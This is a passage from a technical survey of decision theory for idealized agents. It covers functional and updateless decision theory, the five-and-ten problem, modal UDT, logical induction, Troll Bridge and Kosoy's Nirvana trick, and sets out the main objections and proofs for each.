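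They describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change with its choice, and people handle those fairly well. The mathematical example is a weak precedent, though, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent using functional decision theory has to suppose that its function returns "both boxes" even when it is almost certain that the function doesn't.

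The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians do reason from suppositions they know to be false, in proofs by contradiction. There, they accept whatever they can derive from the supposition. His argument has three steps:

1. To evaluate an action the agent won't take, functional decision theory supposes a mathematical falsehood.
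2. Everything follows mathematically from a mathematical falsehood.
3. If supposing works as it does in proofs, then on the supposition that the theory recommends both boxes, the opaque box is empty, contains a million dollars, and contains a round square.

A supporter of the theory should reject the condition in the third step, because an intervention cuts the node off from whatever fixes its value and changes only what lies along the outgoing arrows. Neither the million nor the round square follows. This seems enough to answer the charge that the rule yields contradictions, but it also means that we can't use mathematics to determine where the arrows go.

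Schwarz has a related worry about probabilities. An agent that supposes the function returns a different value is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function returns its actual value. The agent is then certain of some axioms and certain that one of their consequences is false, which the laws of probability forbid. This depends on what the graph contains, because a graph with a node for the function and none for the axioms still has an ordinary probability distribution after the intervention. Leaving out the axioms avoids the incoherence and may be acceptable in a simplified model, but it leaves open which parts of mathematics an agent can safely omit.

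He also asks whether, if the function in fact returns B for one problem and B′ for a different one, we may hold B′ fixed when we suppose that it returns A for the first. If we may not, the theory could recommend an action because of the advantages of some other action in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a mild version of this link between outputs when they describe an agent that wants to get fit and hates the gym, but goes this week because it expects its decision next week to match. That is sensible if the two decisions are alike, but the formula doesn't define how alike they have to be.

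### Finding everything that depends on the function

The graph also has to include every part of the world that depends on the agent's function. Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* to explain why this is hard. Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. On this theory, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself should cooperate, because both will make the same choice and 2 is better than 1. But the agent first has to recognise that its opponent is a copy, which is hard if the opponent's program is written in another language or has been deliberately scrambled.

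Recognising exact copies isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph has one arrow to the opponent's action from the agent's function and another from a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. If the opponent matched the agent less than 75 percent of the time, defecting would be better. The agent therefore needs to know both whether the arrow from its function exists and how strong it is. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to find either, and they are not sure that a satisfactory one exists.

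A sign can also be reversed. William MacAskill, another philosopher, made this the basis of an objection in a 2019 critique of functional decision theory. He imagined a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Perhaps it computes the negative of each answer. Or perhaps people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, and it computes the same function as ours. His argument runs as follows:

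1. What functional decision theory recommends depends on which physical systems compute the agent's function.
2. Which function a system computes depends on what its symbols mean.
3. Nothing in the physical facts about the system always settles what its symbols mean.
4. So there is sometimes no fact about what the theory recommends.

The reversed calculator alone doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the theory, because the theory doesn't need the word "same". We can draw an arrow from the sum to the foreign screen and attach the rule "show the opposite sign". That gives the right display whatever the sign means to the people who use it. If somebody fills a box according to the display, the contents depend on the marks on the screen, and the graph gets those right. But we know the rule because we can type in other sums and watch what the calculator does. An agent facing a single decision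 can't run its own function on the same problem and get a different output. It needs other evidence of how other systems would vary, such as how they respond to similar agents or similar problems, and it has to judge which of those are similar.

A predictor might also run different code that gives the same output. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, who was told to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and saw that the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions. A predictor could likewise work out Andy's answer without going through every step of his reasoning. If it provably reaches the same answer as Andy, Yudkowsky would treat the two computations as one node. If it only usually does, he would draw an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attach a probability of error. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", and thinks the underlying problem is that such graphs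 don't suit uncertainty about related mathematical statements.

No procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. We can still prove that many pairs do, so a commenter on *Decision theory* went too far in concluding that asking whether two programs are equal in this sense is effectively meaningless. The more serious problem is that some programs agree for the wrong reason. Suppose the predictor is a fraud who forecasts "one box" for everyone and so always fills the opaque box. The agent should take both boxes. But if it is going to take only one, its function and the fraud's one-line program give the same output on this problem. An agent that merged them into one node would conclude that taking both boxes would have left the opaque box empty. It would therefore take one box and forgo $1,000, and that choice would itself make the two programs agree.

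The problem remains if we require a proof, because an agent that can prove it will take one box can also prove that its output matches the fraud's. A workable criterion has to count Gauss's short cut as depending on the long addition and exclude the fraud's program, although the outputs are equal in both cases. The natural way to distinguish them relies on knowing what would happen if a computation had a different output, which is what the graph was supposed to tell us. The short cut would still match the long addition if the sum were different, whereas the fraud's forecast would stay the same whatever the agent did.

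Some predictors rely only on a statistical clue. In another comment on the same essay, a reader imagines that Omega looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot has always accompanied a brain fault that makes people answer "one box" to everything, and people with a blue dot have always taken both. The reader thinks an agent should take both boxes here, however accurate the forecasts have been. Functional decision theory gives the same answer, because the dot doesn't depend on the agent's decision function.

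MacAskill challenged the theory with intermediate cases. In one, some physical condition makes people take one box, and another agent checks for the condition and fills the box if the condition is present. If the condition affected the money directly, the theory would treat it like Joe's genes. It seems arbitrary for the theory's advice to change because an agent checked for the condition first.

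We can test how sharp the change is with a mixed case. Suppose that with probability r the predictor runs the agent's function, and otherwise it goes by the dot, which indicates "one box" with probability s. Then

value of one box = (r + (1 − r) × s) × $1,000,000

value of both boxes = (1 − r) × s × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent takes one box whenever r is more than 0.001. The value of taking one box rises smoothly with r, and the advice switches at that threshold. Expected utility normally behaves this way, so the switch isn't an objection in itself. But applying the theory still requires a value for r. Most predictors who are good judges of character neither run the agent's function nor read a dot. They use rough psychological generalisations, and it is hard to say how much of their accuracy comes from modelling the agent's reasoning. MacAskill's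 objection seems strongest here, because the theory's advice depends on a quantity that we may have no way to define.

### Blackmail and the measure of success

Even with a complete graph, some people reject functional decision theory's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent will stop it. She runs it only if she forecasts that the agent will pay. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, even after the threat arrives. If she wrongly forecasts payment with probability e, refusing costs the agent e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses as long as e is below 0.1 percent.

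Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. In his version, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not perfect. The victim will never be in such a situation again, so refusing deters nobody. Functional decision theory recommends refusing because an agent who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz replies that the threat has already arrived, so the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

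Yudkowsky and Soares try to break the tie by arguing that agents who follow their theory end up with more. Schwarz answers that this depends on which agents we compare. Those who pay do better among agents who have received a threat, but those who refuse may do better once we include agents the blackmailer leaves alone. A commenter on his post objected that if the blackmailer never errs, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so the bad result for refusers can't occur. Schwarz replied that his blackmailer can err. He agreed that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he didn't think this average was the right test of a decision theory. Counterfactual mugging produced the same dispute over whether to judge a choice from before or after the agent learns its situation.

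Another difficulty with the appeal to results is that anyone can invent a problem that rewards followers of a particular theory, for example by paying a million to everybody who follows evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success only in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They want a formal definition of fairness but don't have one. Schwarz objects that the informal criterion relies on a particular reading of "depends". A causal decision theorist will say that the result in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent doesn't control, so the problem isn't fair. Without a neutral definition of fairness, we can't use the claim to win every fair problem to decide which theory is right.

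### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz asks why the agent needs to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". For an agent who chooses B, this is false but possible, since there could be agents who choose A. The supposition therefore wouldn't imply every statement, as a contradiction would, and the probabilities would stay coherent.

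He supports the suggestion with a case he calls Procreation:

1. I am deciding whether to have children. I know that it would make me miserable, but I would rather be miserable than not exist.
2. My father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory.
3. If the theory's output were "don't have children", he would probably have followed it, and I would probably not exist.
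4. So functional decision theory tells me to have children and be miserable.

Causal decision theorists in the same position don't have children and live better lives. A commenter replied that the case is inconsistent, because the father's choice would need the same explanation, as would the grandfather's, and so on. Schwarz answered that he had only assumed a significant probability that the father's choice would match, and that he couldn't see how followers of functional decision theory do better here, even statistically. His own supposition avoids the result, because if I were the kind of person who doesn't have children, my father could still have been the kind who does.

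Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar approach, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They objected that the predictor made its forecast about the agent's actual function. The agent would still have to imagine every predictor of that function forecasting as if the function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition. This objection isn't decisive, because if the agent had used a different function all along, a predictor that examined the agent would have examined that one, and its forecast would have changed through ordinary causes. *Decision theory* describes agents that reason this way. They intervene on their "innards", the physical machinery between their senses and their actions, and they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

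As with backtracking, the agent has to let part of the past vary, because becoming a one-boxer only after the predictor examined it would not change the forecast. But here only the part of the past that concerns the agent itself has to vary.

The two suppositions also lead to different choices when the agent faces a copy that has no physical connection with it. In a prisoner's dilemma against a distant program that runs the same algorithm and has never examined the agent, changing the agent's machinery would not change the program. An agent that supposes itself to be of a different kind will therefore defect, while one that supposes a different output for the shared algorithm will cooperate. If cooperating is right, the agent needs the impossible supposition and a graph that shows which programs share its algorithm. If defecting is right, the possible supposition is enough, at least against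 predictors that learned about the agent by examining it.

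## Updateless decision theory: counterfactuals from proofs and from probabilities

Functional decision theory needs a graph that shows which parts of the world depend on the agent's computation. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed earlier, describes the world as a program instead, and the agent has to work out these dependencies by reasoning about that program.

### Dai's rule and its missing part

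In Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S at various points. If S returns Y on input X, every part of the world that calls S with that input receives Y. Other parts may change too, because a predictor might run a different program that always gives the same output as S, or one that gives only the first bit of S's output.

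The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it considers a list of them. Let E be a full record of how all those programs run, and U(E) the utility of that record. For each output Y, the agent forms a probability P_Y(E) that the programs run that way if it returns Y. It then returns the output that maximises

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Under this rule, the agent doesn't update its beliefs on X, which gives the theory its name. Dai uses an urn to show that the agent can still make ordinary predictions. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent gives a probability of red and is scored on accuracy. After one red ball, a Bayesian would say 4/9. Dai's agent also says 4/9, because that answer to the input "one red ball so far" gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Orders that never produce this input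 don't affect the comparison.

In counterfactual mugging, the tails case does matter to an agent that has seen heads. Dai sets the payment at $100 and the prize at $10,000. Suppose returning "pay" raises by d the probability that the predictor forecast payment. In expectation, paying then adds ½ × d × $10,000 and costs ½ × $100, so the agent pays whenever d is more than 0.01.

But the agent needs some way to find d. Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow forms beliefs about the consequences of each output, and calls handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

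Dai revised the rule in February 2010. The first version chose an output only for the input the agent had actually received, on the assumption that good individual outputs would add up to a good policy, but they might not. Suppose somebody copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to pick A or B. Both win $10 if they pick different letters. Because the copies have different inputs, neither can work out what its own choice implies about the other's, and they may both pick A. In the revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent instead finds the policy with the highest expected utility before looking at its input, then returns the output that this policy gives for the input it received (McAllister, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, 2011). In the example, the policy "A for number 1, B for number 2" ties with its reverse for the highest expected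 utility, and the copies coordinate if they break the tie in the same way.

Calculating those expected utilities requires a map from policies to outcomes, which must now come from a module nobody has specified. Researchers have tried to build this module from formal proofs and from probabilities assigned to mathematical statements.

### Searching for proofs

Nesov's *Ambient Decision Theory* describes a variant of Dai's theory that uses first-order logic instead of mathematical intuition. Soares and Fallenstein give an algorithm of this kind. The agent's program is A(), and the world's program, W(), returns a payoff. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

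1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. For each payoff in turn, go through the policies and ask whether PA proves "if A() returns this policy, then W() returns this payoff".
3. Return the first policy for which it does. If there is no such policy, return a default.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's program, the agent first searches for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000 and finds none. At $1,000,000, it finds a proof for taking one box, because the predictor's copy would also take one box and the opaque box would be full. The agent therefore takes one box.

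This approach is appealing because nobody has to locate the agent in the world. If the predictor's copy of the agent is in another programming language or has been scrambled, recognising it is part of the proof. But the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops, because otherwise it might search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want a definition of the best policy and don't expect anyone to run it.

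A more awkward problem is what "if" means in step 2. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. This is harmless in most mathematics, but here the agent reasons about actions it won't take.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it keeps whichever it takes. It knows its own program and the world's. Suppose it doesn't use the algorithm above but looks for a proof of a single sentence that gives a payoff for each note, and then takes the note with the higher payoff. Suppose also that it begins by checking for a proof of this sentence, P:

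If A() = 5 then W() = 5, and if A() = 10 then W() = 0.

The second half looks plainly wrong, but PA proves it. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent checks P first, so it discovers that P has a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the five.
3. It receives $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
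4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can establish this itself, because the argument uses only the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent therefore takes the five. PA hasn't proved anything false, since the agent doesn't take the ten. But the sentence doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had taken the ten, and people working on these problems call such a proof spurious. An agent that checked the sentence with payoffs of 5 and 10 first would have taken the ten, so the choice depends on the order of the search.

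### Blocking the spurious proof

One repair makes the agent start by checking, for each action, whether PA proves that it won't take that action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. It blocks step 2 above. Even if PA proves P, the agent might now take the ten because PA also proves that it won't. To rule that out, PA would have to prove that there is something it doesn't prove, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't do this if it is consistent.

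The agent never applies the rule as long as PA proves only truths. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it, and the proved statement would be false. This is another reason for the halting oracle, because an agent that stopped searching after a million steps could miss a longer proof about itself.

Another repair is to fix the order of the search. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts with the best payoff, which is $10 in the five-and-ten problem. PA can't prove that taking the five yields $10, because the agent would then take the five and receive $5, making the theorem false. It can prove that taking the ten yields $10, so the agent takes the ten.

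Soares and Fallenstein report an argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that PA never proves that an agent using this algorithm rejects a particular policy. If PA did prove this, it would also prove that choosing the policy leads to the best payoff, since anything follows from a falsehood. The agent would then choose that policy. *Third-person counterfactuals*, an essay on how to judge what an agent could have done, shows an exception. An agent that asks about the ten before the five finds a suitable proof at once, and PA can then prove that it doesn't take the five. The exception is harmless because it arises only when the agent has already found a way to get the best payoff.

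The protection doesn't extend to judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider one that always chooses "Low" from the options High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program never chooses Med, so it also proves that if the program chooses Med, it gets 3. *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a test to filter out such results, in which an action counts as leading to a payoff only if PA proves that conditional and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. The test gives no answer for what Med would have paid. It also gives no answer when PA can't connect an action with a single payoff, for example in a world that rewards one action if PA is consistent and the other if it isn't.

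Refusing to answer seems reasonable for the program that always chooses Low. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and it is hard to see what fact would determine what such a rock would have received for choosing High.

### What modal updateless decision theory achieves

Researchers used the modal logic of provability, in which □p means "PA proves p", to prove general results about such agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses it to design programs that read each other's source code. These programs can cooperate without being identical, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) expresses updateless decision theory with a halting oracle in the same logic. The resulting theory,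 modal UDT, represents the agent by a list of formulas, one for each action, and the world by another list, one for each payoff. Exactly one formula in each list is true.

Modal UDT has an optimality theorem that applies to problems where PA proves that any two agents that take the same action receive the same payoff. This condition formalizes the idea of a fair problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares left informal. For every such problem, there is a true statement T such that modal UDT gets the best payoff any agent could get if it searches for proofs from PA together with T.

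To prove this, let T be the list of payoffs that the actions really produce. If some action produces the best payoff, the enlarged axioms prove that it does, so the search stops there at the latest. If the search stopped earlier, at a proof that some action yields a higher payoff, the agent would take that action. Since the axioms are true, it would then receive more than the best payoff available, which is impossible.

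The agent doesn't need T to supply the list of payoffs, because a strong enough consistency axiom also works. Such an axiom states that PA is consistent, that PA is still consistent with that statement added, and so on for as many levels as the problem requires. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem for the same class of problems. Modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory, as long as its proof system can prove what the other theory chooses and receives. For these problems, then, proofs can supply the policy-to-outcome map.

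No single set of axioms is enough for all of them, though. For any agent, we can write a world that computes what that agent does and pays only agents that do something else. The original agent won't collect the payoff, even though the payoff still depends only on the action and some very simple program will collect it.

The theorem also requires that the world depend on the agent only by running its program. A predictor that runs a copy qualifies, but one that forecasts by proving things about the agent doesn't. Two small worlds show how much this matters. The first gives a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and the second gives a good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent doesn't take a. A program that always takes a succeeds in the first, and one that never does succeeds in the second. No modal decision theory succeeds in both:

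1. What a modal agent does depends only on which sentences PA proves.
2. If PA were inconsistent it would prove every sentence, so the agent would do the same thing in both worlds.
3. A proof that the agent takes a in one world and not in the other would therefore also prove that PA is consistent.
4. PA has no such proof, so at least one of the worlds gives a bad outcome.

This is a severe restriction for a theory about predictors. The theorem does not cover a predictor that reasons about the agent without running it, as Gauss summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one.

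Even when the proofs give a definite answer, it may be the wrong one. Change the five-and-ten problem so that the ten is worth $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. PA doesn't prove falsehoods, so any agent that takes the ten will receive $10. Modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA, takes the five. Löb's theorem is again responsible:

1. Suppose PA proves that taking the ten yields nothing.
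2. PA can prove that the five yields $5, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent would take the ten only after finding a proof that the ten yields $10 or $5.
3. Such a proof would contradict the one in step 1 unless the agent doesn't take the ten, so PA would prove that it doesn't.
4. Therefore, if the agent takes the ten, PA proves that it doesn't, and the ten yields nothing.
5. This is what step 1 supposed, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it outright.

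PA doesn't prove that the agent rejects the ten, so this result passes the test in *Third-person counterfactuals*, which concedes that its definition sometimes gives intuitively wrong answers. The agent avoided vacuous proofs by making sure that taking each action was always consistent with PA. But the only situations consistent with PA in which the agent takes the ten are ones where PA's proofs have gone wrong, and those are a poor guide to what the ten is worth.

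### Conditioning on an action the agent won't take

Proofs also cope badly with chance, since the agent can seldom prove exactly what payoff a policy will bring. The obvious alternative is to give probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the agent's own output, and then condition on them:

EU(a) = Σ u × P(W() = u | A() = a)

Scott Garrabrant and others developed logical induction, which provides such probabilities. It treats them as prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on sentences. The method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the price approaches 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one.

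That convergence causes a problem for the formula, because as the agent learns what it will do, the probability of every other action approaches zero, and the probability conditional on such an action becomes a ratio of two numbers close to zero. Suppose the agent in the original five-and-ten problem gives a probability of 0.0009 to taking the ten and finding it worthless, and 0.0001 to taking it and receiving $10. Conditional on taking the ten, it expects 0.1 × $10 = $1. It therefore takes the five and never sees evidence that would correct the mistake.

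The little probability that remains may also come from malfunctions. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent will take the best action only when cosmic rays hit its hardware. The agent may therefore reject that action, even though the conditional probabilities are well defined.

A common remedy is forced exploration, where the agent chooses at random a small fraction of the time. Every action then has a nonzero probability, and in a repeated five-and-ten problem the agent will soon try the ten and learn its value. Exploring makes sense when the information will be useful later, but in a single decision it serves only to keep the conditional probabilities defined. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, also points out that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent forced to explore would eventually press it.

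When the predictor can't foresee exploration, exploration gives the wrong answer, at least by the standards of people who take one box. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and explores in 1 percent of rounds. The predictor knows what the agent usually does but can't tell which rounds are exploratory. The payoffs are then as follows.

| | Agent usually takes one box | Agent usually takes both |
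|---|---|---|
| Takes one box this time | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both this time | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the agent learns that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. If it starts by taking one box, it switches, and after that the opaque box is almost always empty. This table is the same as the causal decision theorist's, even though the agent only conditioned on its own choices. If the predictor had also foreseen the exploratory rounds, taking one box would always have paid $1,000,000 and taking both $1,000, so the agent would have learned to take one box.

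The difficulty is especially severe when the predictor is weaker than the agent, so that the agent can simulate it. One response is to let an early stage of the logical inductor determine when to explore. But the later stages have access to the early stage's decision, so they again condition on an action that this information shows the agent won't take.

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a way to train the market on counterfactual predictions directly. Each trader receives a possible action and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. The scheme scores traders by how well they predicted the results of actions that earlier versions of the agent took. The current agent then uses the market's predictions to assign a definite value to every available action. However, a trader can be accurate about the actions the agent takes and badly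 wrong about the rest. Benson-Tilsen expects that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a baseline.

### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem combines the troubles with proofs and with probabilities. An agent can stay put, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. In the logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, as we normally assume PA to be, crossing is safe.

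Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves, compares its conditional expectations, and uses the chicken rule so that those expectations are defined. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So if it crosses, either the chicken rule made it cross or its reasoning was inconsistent.
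3. The chicken rule applies only if PA proved that the agent wouldn't cross. If it crosses anyway, PA is inconsistent.
4. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent does not cross. Refusing would be sensible if it seriously doubted its axioms, but Demski stresses that it refuses whatever it believed beforehand. He contrasts this with a troll that simply punishes exploration. Such a troll can keep some learning agents off the bridge, but agents that start out expecting crossing to be good will cross and find that it is. Optimistic initial beliefs don't help an agent that reasons logically in Troll Bridge, even though it could cross safely.

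The agent can get across if it stops computing the value of an action by conditioning on it. If it has a separate counterfactual expectation for crossing, that expectation can stay high even after PA proves that crossing is bad, so step 2 no longer follows. For a time, a colleague of Demski's favoured treating counterfactual beliefs like prior probabilities, as largely subjective and constrained only by a few rules of coherence. The main rule would be that a counterfactual about an action has to match what happens when the agent takes it.

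Demski thinks this allows too much. He claims that he can make a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent will accept although together they guarantee a loss, against any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. He doesn't set out the bets, but his small version of Newcomb's problem suggests how they could work. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take only the second box or both, and uses ordinary causal counterfactuals. It then expects $5 from taking the second box alone and $6 from taking both, while its conditional expectations are $10 for the second box alone and $1 for both.

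Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a $9 ticket that pays whatever the agent wins if it takes one box and refunds the $9 if it takes both. The ticket is worth $10 conditional on taking one box, so the agent buys it. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $6 if the agent takes one box. The ticket is now worth only $5 by the agent's counterfactual expectation, so it sells at a $3 loss. Before deciding, the agent also sells the bookmaker, for $2, a similar ticket on taking both boxes, and it buys that ticket back for $5 at the moment of choice. The agent therefore loses $3 whichever choice it makes.

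Critics of such arguments often point out that an agent that saw the second round coming could refuse the first. The bets also work only if the agent gives both choices some real probability beforehand. They don't constrain its beliefs about an action it is certain not to take, which is the case that conditioning couldn't handle.

Demski also has an argument about learning. Suppose an agent with causal counterfactuals takes one box and receives $10. It concludes that taking both would have given it $11. It never finds out otherwise, because when it does take both, it gets $1 and concludes that one box would have given it nothing. In a market for counterfactuals, a trader who correctly says that taking both would have given $1 loses money on every round in which the agent takes one box. If the bets were conditional, bets on taking both would be refunded in those rounds, and traders could profit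 only by predicting the results of choices the agent actually makes. A causal decision theorist would say that $11 is the correct figure, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already think that the forecast should vary with the choice.

If Demski is right that the two expectations should agree, Troll Bridge is a problem for everyone, because the agent that conditions refuses to cross. He proposes that the two expectations agree in every real situation without either being derived from the other. Suppose the agent counterfactually expects 10 from crossing. That expectation may lead it to cross even if PA has proved that crossing is bad, so in the argument above, its crossing no longer shows that PA is inconsistent. Löb's theorem then doesn't apply, PA never proves that crossing is bad, and the conditional expectation can also be 10.

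This is an attractive idea, but Demski hadn't constructed a theory with these properties. One possibility he considers is to make conditional bets basic instead of defining them by a ratio of probabilities. A proof that crossing is bad could then leave the price of such a bet unchanged, as long as crossing never turned out badly in practice. He admits that this would depart radically from the usual understanding of conditional probability. None of his proposals deals with counterfactual mugging either, because they evaluate actions and not policies.

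In the discussion of the essay, a reader working on infra-Bayesianism asked for a problem that an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it doesn't give probability 1 to everything provable. Demski didn't think he could produce one. He found it plausible that such an agent would cross the bridge, because it would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept it from crossing. But he doubted that this would explain what correct reasoning about the bridge looks like.

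## Maximin with a reward for proving the predictor wrong

In Kosoy's method, an imagined opponent called Murphy can choose any forecast, but the agent's reward for a wrong forecast is so large that Murphy usually does best by forecasting correctly. So the method doesn't need to specify what the predictor would have forecast if the agent had chosen differently.

### Newcomb's problem with a bonus

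To turn a problem with a predictor into a game against Murphy, we proceed as follows:

1. Wherever the predictor would forecast what the agent does in some situation, Murphy guesses instead, and the predictor acts on the guess.
2. The agent doesn't see the guess before it acts.
3. If the situation arises and the agent does something else, it receives a bonus B on top of its usual payoff. If the guess was right, or the situation never arises, the payoffs stay as they were.
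4. The agent chooses the deterministic policy with the highest expected payoff in the worst case, counting everything Murphy might guess.

Kosoy and Appel call the state that an agent reaches by contradicting a guess Nirvana, and the device as a whole the Nirvana trick. In Newcomb's problem it gives these payoffs:

| | Murphy guesses one box | Murphy guesses both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | B |
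| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 + B | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 whatever B is, because Murphy can predict that choice correctly. Taking one box is worth B or $1,000,000, whichever is smaller. With no bonus, the agent takes both boxes, as plain maximin recommends. It switches to one box when B exceeds $1,000.

At that point the agent still undervalues taking one box. If B is $50,000, Murphy guesses "both boxes" and lets the agent prove the guess wrong, because the agent then gets a $50,000 bonus instead of the $1,000,000 in a full box. Once B reaches $1,000,000, a wrong guess no longer reduces what the agent gets, so the agent values taking one box at the full $1,000,000.

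Murphy's guess has to stay hidden from the agent. An agent that could see it would do the opposite and collect the bonus every time, much as an agent that reads the predictor's letter M or N can always choose the other option.

### Counterfactual mugging

Kosoy's own example was repeated counterfactual mugging with a prize of 1, a payment of 0.1 and a bonus of 2. Murphy guesses at the start of each round, before the coin toss. On tails, the agent gets the prize if Murphy guessed that it would pay, but it makes no choice that could test the guess. On heads, the agent pays or refuses, which confirms or contradicts the guess. An agent that pays after Murphy guessed "refuse" receives 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 on heads, and one that refuses after Murphy guessed "pay" receives 2. The expected payoffs per round are as follows.

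| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | ½ × 1 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.45 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.9 = 0.95 |
| Agent refuses | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 | 0 |

Murphy does best by guessing correctly, whichever policy the agent chooses. Paying is therefore worth 0.45 and refusing is worth 0, the same as when the predictor is assumed to be always right. The agent would also pay with a smaller bonus, as long as it is more than 0.1, and paying is worth the full 0.45 once the bonus reaches 1.

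These figures compare policies before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads and the prize is out of reach, an agent might be expected to change its mind, but infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that prevents this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the rule for problems with finitely many outcomes. For each possibility that Murphy might choose, the agent keeps a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a payoff function f at

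λ × E[f] + b

with the expectation taken under μ. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of μ that fits what it has seen, without scaling that part back up, and adds the expected payoff of the excluded histories to b. It then rescales all the possibilities together, which doesn't affect how it ranks policies.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If Murphy guessed "pay", the prize on tails adds ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the offset, so paying is worth 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.45 and refusing is worth 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5. If Murphy guessed "refuse", the offset stays at 0, so paying is worth ½ × 1.9 = 0.95 and refusing is worth 0. These values are the same as before the toss, so the agent still pays, because the worst case is 0.45 for paying and 0 for refusing.

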